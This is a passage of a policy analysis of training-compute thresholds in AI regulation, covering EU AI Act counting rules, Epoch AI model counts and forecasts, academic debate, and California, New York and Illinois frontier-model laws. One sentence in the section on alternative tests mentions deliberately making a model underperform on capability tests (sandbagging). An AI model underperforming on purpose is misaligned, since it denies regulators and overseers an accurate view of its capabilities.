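| 9.9 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^21 | 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
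| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 3.3 × 10^21 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 |

The Commission chose a relative test because training on a given amount of data takes more operations when the model is larger. A fixed threshold would therefore have caught small changes to large models and missed more extensive changes to small ones.

The combined total still seems to count indirectly for large modifications. A company that uses more than 3.3 × 10^24 operations to modify the model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 becomes a provider and has to calculate its model's cumulative compute. The Commission requires providers to include the training behind any existing weights they start from, so this company's total would exceed 10^25.

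A modifier that neither knows nor can estimate the original model's compute must use a substitute threshold. If the original model poses no systemic risk, that threshold is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22. The modification of 2 × 10^23 is six times the threshold, so the modifier would take on ordinary duties that it would have avoided if it had known the original model's compute. Microsoft had pointed out that the draft code of practice required developers to disclose their compute only to the authorities. A developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore increase its customers' legal duties.

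The AI Office and the Commission both expected few modifications to reach the new limits soon. But the underlying question is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third test is only an indication of that. DLA Piper reports having seen fine-tuning quickly change a model's capabilities while using far less than a third of the original compute. It gives no names or measurements, so this is weak evidence of how often it happens, but it is still a reason for modifiers not to treat the one-third test as a guarantee.

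### Gaps in the count and proposed remedies

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, compared the European and American rules before the guidelines appeared. Executive Order 14110 had no provision on whether fine-tuning counted towards its 10^26 threshold, whereas the AI Act counts it. They found that the reuse of earlier models was a problem for both sets of rules. When a new model is trained on an older one's outputs, some of the computation behind its abilities took place in an earlier training run, by the same developer or another.

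They did not want regulators to count all fine-tuning. It typically costs less than 1% of pre-training, and one hosting site alone listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. They recommended that the United States count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They derived this figure from a published relationship between compute and test loss, a measure of a model's errors on text it has not seen. The smallest improvement they could reliably tell from noise was a 2% fall in the loss, which takes about 14.4% more compute:

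0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

The exponent comes from the published relationship, and they rounded the result up to 15%. They acknowledged that some methods improve a model considerably with much less compute, which fits DLA Piper's observation. Like the European guidelines, their test would not count the modification of 2 × 10^23 operations, because it is only about 2% of the original compute. A modification of 2 × 10^24 operations to the same model, about 20%, would count under their test and bring the total to 1.19 × 10^25. An independent modifier in Europe making that change would still be below the one-third threshold.

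For reused models, Pistillo and Villalobos recommended that both jurisdictions raise the count by up to about tenfold to reflect the computation saved. A model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations might then count as up to 2 × 10^25. They proposed similar adjustments for developers that enlarge an existing model, and for the computation a model uses when it answers questions. The Commission instead exempted the parent model's training altogether. Its rule leaves the saving uncounted, but it is easier to apply, because the saving differs from model to model and, as Pistillo and Villalobos conceded, the available estimates come from experiments not designed to measure it.

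Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche argued in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025) that distillation, fine-tuning and small specialised models could soon make training compute a poor guide to risk. They asked the AI Office to reconsider its use for both classes of model. They wrote the paper for a Brussels think tank, with support from Amazon and Microsoft among others, but took sole responsibility for its conclusions.

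### How much the counting rules can change

The counting rules currently make little difference to developers whose models are well above the threshold of 10^25 operations. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, would fall below it only if almost three quarters of its training were not counted. The AI Office noted in its draft that pre-training still made up the vast majority of the total for the most advanced models, and no plausible rule would exclude pre-training. By contrast, raising the threshold to 10^26 would have put the model below it.

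The counting rules matter far more for companies just below the threshold, especially those that modify other companies' models. Between April and July 2025, the amount of computation that an independent company could add to the 9.9 × 10^24 model without taking on any duties rose a thousandfold, from 3.3 × 10^21 to 3.3 × 10^24 operations, even though the threshold in Article 51 stayed the same.

A counting rule that lowers the total can also help a provider that has already crossed the threshold. When a provider argues that its model is not among the most advanced, the European Commission will consider how far the total exceeds 10^25 operations. The provider must still carry out the systemic-risk duties while it waits for an answer. If developers use a larger share of their computation for synthetic data and later training, the rules for those stages will also affect the leading models.

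Microsoft's paper offers some evidence that when a rule applies automatically, the dispute shifts to how its number is defined. The company did not get a threshold of 10^26, but the Commission dropped the combined total and relaxed the rules on estimation, as Microsoft had asked. The company achieved less on synthetic data, where the recital limited what the Commission could concede.

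## Measurements: which models each number catches and whether compute tracks risk

### The thresholds in money

Jack Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, converted both thresholds into money in March 2024. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated that a developer would spend about $10 million on computing for a training run at the European threshold and about $104 million at the American one. He assumed that the developer rented Nvidia's H100 chips for $2 an hour each, worked with 8-bit numbers and achieved 40% of the maximum speed, or 8 × 10^14 operations per second:

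10^25 ÷ (8 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 3.47 million chip-hours

3.47 million × $2 × 1.5 ≈ $10.4 million

The factor of 1.5 allows for bugs, hardware trouble and failed runs.

The result depends heavily on these assumptions. An H100 is only about half as fast with 16-bit numbers, which would double both costs. Prices also fall. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much computation each year as the year before. At that rate, the $10.4 million run of March 2024 would cost about $5 million in autumn 2026.

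Clark thought that very few companies had spent $100 million on a single run, but that many had spent more than $10 million. He guessed that Mistral, which had recently released Mistral Large, was one of them. He predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies and systems than it had expected when it drafted the law.

### Counting the models

Later counts support Clark's prediction. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computation used to train AI models, has a list running to mid-2025 that includes 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations. Twelve developers built them, including Saudi Aramco, Huawei and Mistral. In December 2023, The Future Society knew of only two such models. Epoch estimates that Mistral Large used 1.1 × 10^25 operations and its successor 2.1 × 10^25, so Mistral, which France had wanted to protect, probably crossed the threshold within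 months of the deal. Both models would be far below a threshold of 10^26.

Only two models on the list exceed 10^26. Epoch is fairly confident about xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26. It puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 but calls this estimate speculative and gives a plausible range that starts at 5 × 10^25. On these estimates, the American threshold would have missed GPT-4.5, which at 6.4 × 10^25 is OpenAI's largest model with a numerical estimate.

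Epoch rates nine of the 33 entries as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative, and eight of the speculative ones have no numerical estimate. Six estimates are 1.2 × 10^25 or lower, so a modest error could mean those models are actually below the 10^25 threshold. Epoch believes another 22 models are below the threshold but cannot confidently rule out that they exceed it.

When a developer publishes too little about a model, Epoch often estimates its training compute from its test scores. It plots scores against compute for models whose compute is known, and uses the plot to find how much compute usually goes with a given score. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, used 7.9 × 10^24 operations, but its scores suggested 1.5 × 10^25. A regulator relying on this method would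 have wrongly placed the model above the European threshold.

Secondary reports from spring 2026 give counts of 12 and of more than 30, about 12 days apart, so they do not provide a reliable update. The website Tech Jacks Solutions noticed the jump, suggested that new releases and changes in Epoch's counting might explain it, and treated the figure as unconfirmed.

Outsiders also have less information. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the most capable systems are the least transparent and that developers increasingly withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes, the two inputs to the standard formula for training compute. The training compute of closed models from 2026 is therefore largely undisclosed, and nobody outside the companies can say with confidence how many exceed either threshold.

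### Forecasts to 2028

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They started with all the computation used for AI worldwide and assumed it would grow about 4.1-fold each year, a weighted average of two estimates (3.4 and 6.3) that gives the lower one three times the weight.

They then assumed that developers would use 40% of this computation to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years. The rest would go to research experiments, running models for users and other work. The largest model of each year would take between 5% and 50% of the training computation.

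Kumar and Manning divided the remainder using a pattern in Epoch's data for 2017 to 2023. When they grouped models by size, each group received roughly ten times as much total computation as the group of models a tenth the size. This pattern puts about 90% of training computation in models within a factor of ten of the largest. They then filled each group with randomly chosen models until they had used up its computation, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times with varying assumptions.

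"Trends in Frontier AI Model Count: A Forecast to 2028" forecasts a median of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with the middle 90% of simulations ranging from 103 to 306. For models above 10^26 FLOP, the median is 81 and the range is 45 to 148. The medians for the end of 2026 are 77 and 24. Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would therefore delay growth in the number of covered models by only about two years, since the 2028 median at the higher threshold (81) is close to the 2026 median at the lower one (77).

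Kumar and Manning checked the method against 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within their ranges. This is a weak test because they had used the same years to build the model. Their estimate of 23 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024 is more informative. Epoch had found 24, although Kumar and Manning had used Epoch's data to set the size of that year's largest model.

The number of models forecast to exceed a threshold can differ from the number that face legal obligations. Epoch's database includes only notable models, so the number above a threshold may be higher. But some models are never offered in the EU, and some image and video generators may not count as general-purpose. Stanford HAI reports that the computing power behind notable models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If total computation for AI grows that slowly, fewer models will cross the thresholds than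 the median forecasts suggest.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method, projecting the cost of the largest training run and the number of notable models released each year. It forecast about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, or between 10 and 80 under varied assumptions about investment and competition, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The two forecasts agree fairly well, but they use the same database and would share its errors.

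Erben and colleagues were much less certain. Their projections of the number of models above 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. An authority could handle 25 models with a small staff but not 2,007, so the range is too wide to help it plan.

### Thresholds that follow the largest training run

A frontier-relative threshold is a fraction of the largest training run so far, so it rises whenever a developer sets a new record. Kumar and Manning describe a version in which the regulator identifies the largest existing model at the start of a three-month period. Any new model trained during that period with at least a tenth of that model's training compute would have to meet extra reporting requirements.

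They forecast that a threshold set at one-tenth of the largest training run would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028. A threshold at about a third of the largest run would cover a median of six to eight, and one at about a thirtieth would cover 20 to 24. The medians barely change from year to year, but the ranges are wide, running from six to 35 models a year for the one-tenth threshold.

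| | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | At least a tenth of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's list, mid-2025 | 33 | 2 | 6 of the 25 with numerical estimates |
| New models in 2025 | 22 | 7 | 14 |
| New models in 2026 | 32 | 17 | 15 |
| New models in 2027 | 40 | 23 | 16 |
| New models in 2028 | 48 | 34 | 15 |
| All models by end of 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | No running total |

The rows after the first are median forecasts. For the fixed thresholds, the number of new models is the difference between one year's median total and the next, so it is approximate.

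A relative threshold fits the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which also moves with the most advanced models. It fits less well if the concern is absolute capability, because a model that could help someone build a weapon remains just as dangerous after a competitor trains a larger one.

A line set at one-tenth of the largest model's training compute could move abruptly. Before Grok-3's release in February 2025, the largest model on Epoch's list was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25, so the line would have stood at 5 × 10^24. Grok-3 would have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25. A new model trained with as much compute as GPT-4o, which Epoch puts at 3.8 × 10^25, would have been well above the old line but below the new one, so one company's training run would have changed its rivals' legal position.

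Erben and colleagues warned that a relative threshold could make planning difficult and encourage leading developers to disclose information strategically. For example, a company could announce a very large training run early to exempt its own smaller models from the duties. They considered it a more serious flaw that the threshold would rise with the largest run even if better algorithms let smaller models achieve the same capabilities. They suggested tying the threshold to the overall growth trend instead of a single model, which would make it harder to manipulate. Regulators would then have to decide which models to include in the trend.

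### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued that compute was the best available way to choose which models regulators should examine. Developers can estimate it before training, calculate it easily, and cannot reduce it without making the model somewhat less capable. Compute also rises with spending, so a threshold can spare small developers.

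The argument that compute is related to risk has several steps. More training compute reduces a model's loss, or prediction errors, in a fairly regular way. Lower loss tends to go with greater capabilities. More capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them, and more people are likely to rely on them, which makes their failures more serious.

The evidence is strongest for the first step. Erben and colleagues reproduce a comparison of 231 language models in which larger training runs clearly achieved lower losses. They report that compute also helps predict average performance over many tasks, but is not a reliable guide to performance on a single task. That limitation is serious because many of the dangers that concern regulators, such as help with a cyberattack, depend on particular skills.

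None of these studies measures how much harm models cause at different levels of compute. Heim and Koessler called compute a crude proxy for capabilities and an even cruder one for the risk of large-scale harm. Erben and colleagues wrote that the relationship between capabilities and systemic risk is poorly understood. The evidence therefore supports using compute to estimate a model's general capability much more than to estimate its danger.

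Heim and Koessler therefore wanted compute to trigger notification, testing and risk assessment, and the test results to determine which protective measures a developer must keep. They accepted precautionary measures above a threshold if regulators could later remove them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* takes much the same position, describing a threshold as a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny.

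The American order fitted this role well because it only required reports, whereas the AI Act also requires providers to mitigate systemic risks.

Outsiders' ability to verify compute is still largely theoretical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on companies' own figures and had no independent technical means of checking them. Cloud providers could supply billing and usage records, but about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues. They also suggested looking for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. Epoch's version of this method has an average error of 2.2, so it could expose gross under-reporting but not a developer that reported 9 × 10^24 operations instead of 1.2 × 10^25.

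### Hooker's objections

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued against compute thresholds in a 2024 paper. As Erben and colleagues summarise it, she found no clear scientific justification for either 10^25 or 10^26, and said the relationship between compute and capability was becoming less predictable, with small models often outperforming larger ones. She also argued that counting only training compute would miss the effects of better data and optimisation, that the rules didn't explain how to treat newer model designs, and that any fixed threshold might soon be obsolete.

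Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had identified real problems but misunderstood what thresholds were for. They argued that mistakes in a first filter are acceptable if a closer examination follows. This answers the objection about harmless models above the threshold, but not the one about dangerous models below it, because those models are never selected for examination.

Erben and colleagues relied on the Commission's power to designate models below the threshold. They responded to the criticism that the numbers were arbitrary by saying that regulators should choose a threshold that covers a set number of leading models. That would justify 10^25 or 10^26 on administrative grounds, but it would not show that models become dangerous at that level of compute.

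They answered the remaining objections by proposing regular updates to the threshold and measurement methods, with reviews twice a year. The Commission has not changed the AI Act's threshold, so Hooker's warning about fixed thresholds still applies to it in practice.

### DeepSeek, GPT-5 and computation at the time of use

DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, is a clear example of capability at low compute. DeepSeek published both inputs to the standard formula, 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens:

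6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a third of the European threshold. DeepSeek then trained V3 further to produce R1, which works through problems step by step before answering. According to Erben and colleagues, this later training took about 20% of R1's total compute, which would put the total at about 4.1 × 10^24, still less than half the threshold.

Much of the saving came from V3's design, which uses only a small share of the model's 671 billion parameters for each token. A model that used all of them would have needed about 6 × 10^25 operations to train on the same text, far above the threshold. *Beyond FLOPs*, by the lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, cites this type of design, along with several newer ones, as a reason to expect existing thresholds to become obsolete. It also warns that developers might stop training at the threshold to avoid regulation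 and release worse models as a result, but it gives no example of a company that has done so.

Epoch AI's check of its own method is a more systematic test of how well compute tracks capability. DeepSeek's earlier V2 model used 10^24 operations but scored like a model trained with 4.6 × 10^24. Llama 3.1 405B scored like a model trained with somewhat less compute than it had used. The method's average error, a factor of 2.2, is small compared with the tenfold gap between the two legal thresholds, so compute can separate broad classes of models from the same period. But it is a poor guide to whether a model just above 10^25 operations is more capable than one just below.

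GPT-5 raises doubts about using compute to compare models released at different times. By outside estimates, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. OpenAI has published neither figure, so this is weaker evidence than DeepSeek's own numbers. If the estimates are right, GPT-5 would rank below GPT-4.5 by compute despite being more capable. GPT-5 could still exceed 10^25 operations, but if it used less than 4.6 × 10^25, it would fall below a relative threshold based on Grok-3, while GPT-4.5 would be above it.

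Erben and colleagues identified two developments that could undermine compute thresholds. Algorithms might improve faster than training runs grow, in which case the threshold would have to fall and would cover many older models. Or developers might keep reusing the same base model and improve it with additional training that takes little compute. Erben and colleagues thought this would make compute thresholds useless as an early warning, but saw no sign of it when they wrote. Judging by R1 and GPT-5, later training seems to have become more important, though R1 still needed a large base model.

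Experiments show that a little extra training can improve a small model's performance on a particular task. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a school mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% as much compute as its original training. They also note that small models seem to lack the broader reasoning ability of large ones. Compute may therefore still help identify general-purpose capability, even where it does not reveal a specific skill.

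Developers and users can also improve results by using more computation when a model answers a question. For example, the model may write out a longer chain of reasoning, or produce several answers and choose the best. The training total does not include this computation. Epoch did not use test scores to estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and similar models, because the extra computation may change the relationship between training compute and scores. Heim and Koessler had already cited estimates that improvements made after the main training run could help as much as a five- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

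Erben and colleagues wanted a threshold aimed at developers to exclude the compute used to run a model after training, because users and other companies often decide how much to use. They would count the compute used to run a model as part of its training, which can be far more than the compute used to learn from the results. For example, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it. If developers train more language models in this way, training compute will rise and again reflect more of the effort behind their capabilities.

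### The Joint Research Centre study and 10^26

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the European threshold to 10^26, the figure Microsoft had also requested. They thought that 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk, and that regulators should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The study carries a notice that its recommendations are not the Commission's position.

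Erben and colleagues' recommendation rests mainly on a choice about the rule's purpose. They acknowledged that 10^25 could be reasonable if the EU wanted to cover more models, and they offered no test showing that models between 10^25 and 10^26 were safe.

Erben and colleagues proposed a threshold of 10^26 to cover 10 to 20 models, but only two models on Epoch's list exceeded it in mid-2025. By Kumar and Manning's median estimates, the total would reach seven by the end of that year, still below the target, and 24 by the end of 2026, above it. Erben and colleagues expected to see the threshold raised regularly, so their proposal makes more sense as a starting point than as a permanent number.

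The researchers who support compute thresholds are also a small group. Lennart Heim co-wrote this study and, with Koessler, the 2024 paper. Jaime Sevilla, who also co-wrote the study, directs Epoch AI. Others can check their calculations, but agreement between the papers is not confirmation by independent teams.

### What other tests would leave open to dispute

Each proposed replacement for compute would improve on some of its weaknesses and create new questions of definition:

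| Test | When regulators could apply it | What companies could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, from an estimate | Which operations count, and whose |
| Capability tests | After at least some training | Which tests, what score, and how hard testers must try |
| Number of users | After release | Who counts as a user |
| Training cost | Before training, from a budget | Which expenses count, and at what prices |
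| Compute adjusted for efficiency | Before training, if regulators agree on a correction | How much better the algorithms are |
| A combination | When the necessary results are available | Each component, and how to combine them |

Capability tests come closest to measuring what regulators care about, and they could identify a model like DeepSeek's. But a model's score depends on the wording of the questions and on how much help testers give it. Erben and colleagues add that a developer can deliberately make a model underperform (sandbagging) or submit a different version from the one it releases. A company near a cutoff would therefore have many more grounds to dispute its result than under a compute threshold.

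In 2023, Stanford CRFM proposed several measures, including the number of users. This would cover a popular small model that compute misses, but regulators could not apply it before release. People would also disagree about who counts as a user, since a company may sell access to another business whose product reaches millions of people. Heim and Koessler therefore preferred to use this measure alongside compute.

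Training cost is easier to understand than a count of operations, but the same computation can cost very different amounts. For a run of 10^26 operations, Clark calculated about $69 million on newer H100 chips and $119 million on older A100s, before any allowance for failures. A threshold of $100 million would cover only the A100 run. Regulators would also have to decide whether to include salaries and failed experiments, and how to price computing done on chips a company already owns.

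Heim and Koessler also considered effective compute, which adjusts a model's training compute for better algorithms. If a new method needed only a quarter of the usual computation, a model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations would count as 1.6 × 10^25 and exceed the European threshold. This would track capability better than a raw count, but it is hard to prove that the correct factor is four and not two. A factor of two would give 8 × 10^24 and leave the model below the threshold. Erben and colleagues thought that measuring such gains at the scale of leading models would require prohibitively expensive experiments.

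Combining measures can correct some of these errors, but the result depends on whether a model must meet one condition or all of them. A rule that required either high compute or a high test score would cover efficient models like DeepSeek's, as well as large models with ordinary scores. A rule that required both would exclude both kinds of model. The AI Act already has elements of each version, since designation can add models below the threshold and rebuttal can remove models above it.

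Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn doubted that compute was the right metric but still wanted clear numerical limits, because a qualitative test with several parts would create too much uncertainty. Companies can predict how a compute threshold will apply to them more easily than they can with a capability test, although the capability test relates more directly to the risk.

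## Later US laws: what became of 10^26

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful AI models, which apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That is the threshold in Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. California's law dates from September 2025, New York's from December 2025 and Illinois' from July 2026. Legislators in all three states replaced a test of the model's cost with one of its developer's revenue, and gave officials less power to revise the compute threshold.

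Most of the evidence comes from comparing successive versions of the bills. These comparisons show which words lawmakers added or deleted, but rarely why. Lawmakers could adopt the same amendment to satisfy a company, match another state's law, or avoid a veto.

### SB 1047: compute and cost

Senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047 went through the California legislature in 2024, while the federal order was still in force. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted that the bill's compute threshold mirrored the federal one. But the bill added the condition that the computation cost more than $100 million at the average market price of cloud computing when training began. According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, the cost test was meant to exclude models developed by small companies.

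Crossing the threshold would have had much more serious consequences than under the federal order. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the June version, lists the duties. Before training, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down. It would have been barred from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The maximum penalty for a first violation would have been 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, so the maximum would have been at least $10 million for any model that met the cost test.

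Because a model had to meet both conditions, the stricter one decided whether the bill applied. On Jack Clark's assumptions of March 2024, 10^26 operations cost about $69 million on Nvidia's H100 chips, before any allowance for failed runs. The amount of computation that cost $100 million was therefore:

(100 ÷ 69) × 10^26 ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP

The bill would not have covered a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which exceeds the compute threshold, because training it would have cost less than $100 million. If a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computation each year, $100 million would buy about 3.5 × 10^26 operations after three years. The cost test would thus have raised the effective threshold without an amendment. The compute test could still have been the stricter one for models trained on older chips, which are more expensive per operation.

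The June version created a Frontier Model Division, which had to update the compute thresholds by regulation every year from 2027. Only the legislature could change the $100 million floor, a point the committee cited to reassure critics. The Division could therefore have narrowed the law by raising the compute threshold but could hardly have widened it. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would have added no models, because at Clark's prices a model of that size cost about $7 million.

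Legislators later dropped the Division and gave the power to the state's Government Operations Agency. They also changed the rule for companies that fine-tune a covered model. In June the rule had applied to fine-tuning that used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, whatever the cost. The later version, in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act*, also required the fine-tuning to cost more than $10 million. On Clark's assumptions, 3 × 10^25 operations already cost about $21 million, so the new requirement would not have excluded any company until prices had roughly halved.

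Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The Future Society, which had wanted strict European duties to start at 10^24 operations, supported it even though its threshold was a hundred times higher. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade associations TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed it. All these groups took positions on the bill as a whole, so their positions do not show who wanted the cost test or the change of agency.

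Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data.

Newsom objected to using size as a test of danger, so raising or lowering the threshold would not have met his objection. Yet a year later he signed a law with the same 10^26 threshold. He may have considered size an acceptable trigger for disclosure but not for the heavier duties of SB 1047, or the politics may have changed; the two texts are consistent with either explanation.

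### SB 53: revenue replaces cost

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, required developers to publish information about their models and how they manage risks. It kept the compute threshold, dropped the cost test and divided developers into two groups. Anyone who trains a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" must also, together with its affiliates, have had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

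Every frontier developer must report serious safety incidents and publish a short report with each new model, covering matters such as its intended uses and any restrictions. Only large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the bill defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must also summarise their risk assessments, including those for models they use internally.

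The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists 13 changes that legislators had made "to address opposition concerns". This is better evidence of motive than a comparison of texts, because the committee gives a reason. Three of the changes directly concerned who or what the bill covered:

- The revenue test rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- Foundation models below the compute threshold dropped out of the bill.
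- The Attorney General lost the power to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation.

The other ten changes mostly concerned duties, penalties and exemptions. For example, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The opponents' concerns therefore extended well beyond the trigger, and none of the listed changes altered the 10^26 figure.

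The loss of the Attorney General's power may matter most in the long run. Under the final bill, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year from 2027 and recommends changes, but the legislature has to pass another law to adopt them. The threshold stays at 10^26 if legislators do nothing, or if opponents defeat a change in committee or in a floor vote in either house.

Anthropic is the only frontier developer the committee names as a supporter of SB 53. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed it unless amended, as did CCIA, the trade group that had asked the federal government for a common way of counting compute. The committee attributes the changes to the opposition in general, and warns that some groups may not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments.

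### New York's rewrite

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The act's original terms defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of over $100 million, according to National Law Review. SB 1047 had used the same two tests.

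The amendment to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed the act's main article before it took effect and replaced it. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* that the legislature originally defined a large developer by compute but now uses California's revenue test of $500 million. The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

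According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), compute is the only numerical test in the amended definition of a frontier model. The amendment therefore relieved some developers of the heavier duties while potentially bringing others into the lighter tier. On Clark's assumptions and the same fall in prices, $100 million would buy about 3 × 10^26 operations in autumn 2026, so the original cost test would have excluded a model trained with 2 × 10^26. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires that model's developer to publish at least the short report.

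Developers will report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services instead of the Attorney General, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes that the office may adopt rules to implement the Act. That power does not obviously include changing a number written into the Act, so a new threshold would probably require another vote.

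Both law firms and MultiState say the amendment brought the Act closer to California's law. Common definitions help companies that operate in both states, and legislators can more easily defend a threshold that another state already uses. Either reason could explain the amendment even if no company asked for that particular revenue test. Trump had also signed an order against state AI laws days before Hochul signed the Act, which gave New York another reason to avoid being the only state with its approach.

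### Illinois copies the number and adds audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois' SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 7 July 2026. It has the same compute and revenue thresholds as the other two laws. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the compute threshold also matches the one in Executive Order 14110, which had been out of force for almost 18 months when Pritzker signed the law.

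Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the threshold definitions in the Illinois, New York and California laws "materially identical", but the duties differ more. From 2028, the Illinois law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, the kind of requirement that California's legislators had removed from SB 53. It also requires large developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, as in New York, whereas California allows 15 days.

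Large developers in Illinois also share the cost of administering the Act, so each has a small financial reason to want more companies above the revenue line.

Illinois has the weakest provision for reviewing the 10^26 threshold. An earlier bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), would have required a state department to review the definitions and recommend updates. The enacted law instead requires the emergency management agency to publish a yearly report from 2029, including "recommended updates to this Act, if any". The law does not separately require the agency to reconsider the threshold.

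Epoch AI and others expect the number of models above 10^26 to grow quickly. If legislators meant to cover only a handful of models, they will have to amend all three laws to keep the number that small.

The Illinois law also specifies how to count training compute. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The federal order had left this point open. Unlike the European guidelines, the Illinois definition does not mention synthetic data.

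It also leaves unclear whether a company that modifies someone else's model must count the computation used to train the original. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^23 operations to fine-tune a model that another developer trained with 2 × 10^26. If the original run counts towards the company's total, the company becomes a frontier developer after contributing about 0.1% of the computation. If only its own work counts, it is far below the threshold. SB 1047 settled this with a separate threshold for fine-tuning, but the later law has no equivalent.

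Another bill before the Illinois General Assembly used the numbers for the opposite purpose, to protect developers. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. Developers that met certain conditions, including publishing a safety protocol, would have gained protection from liability for critical harms they had not caused intentionally or recklessly. A developer would therefore have wanted its model to qualify, which was easier because the model had to meet only one of the two thresholds.

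### Whom the revenue test spares

| Law or bill | Compute threshold | Money test | Relationship between the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | 10^26 | Training cost over $100 million | A model must meet both |
| SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million | Compute alone brings light duties; both bring heavier ones |
| RAISE Act, original terms | 10^26 | Computing cost over $100 million | A model must meet both; compute also defines a large developer |
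| RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue displaces compute as the test of a large developer |
| SB 315 (2026) | 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million | Same as SB 53, with audits for large developers |

The revenue test mainly exempts companies with large investments but little revenue. A start-up that raises $2 billion, has $50 million in annual revenue and trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations must publish the short report and disclose serious incidents, but it doesn't need a risk framework or, in Illinois, an audit. SB 1047 could have covered the same model because its cost test was based on training spending rather than revenue.

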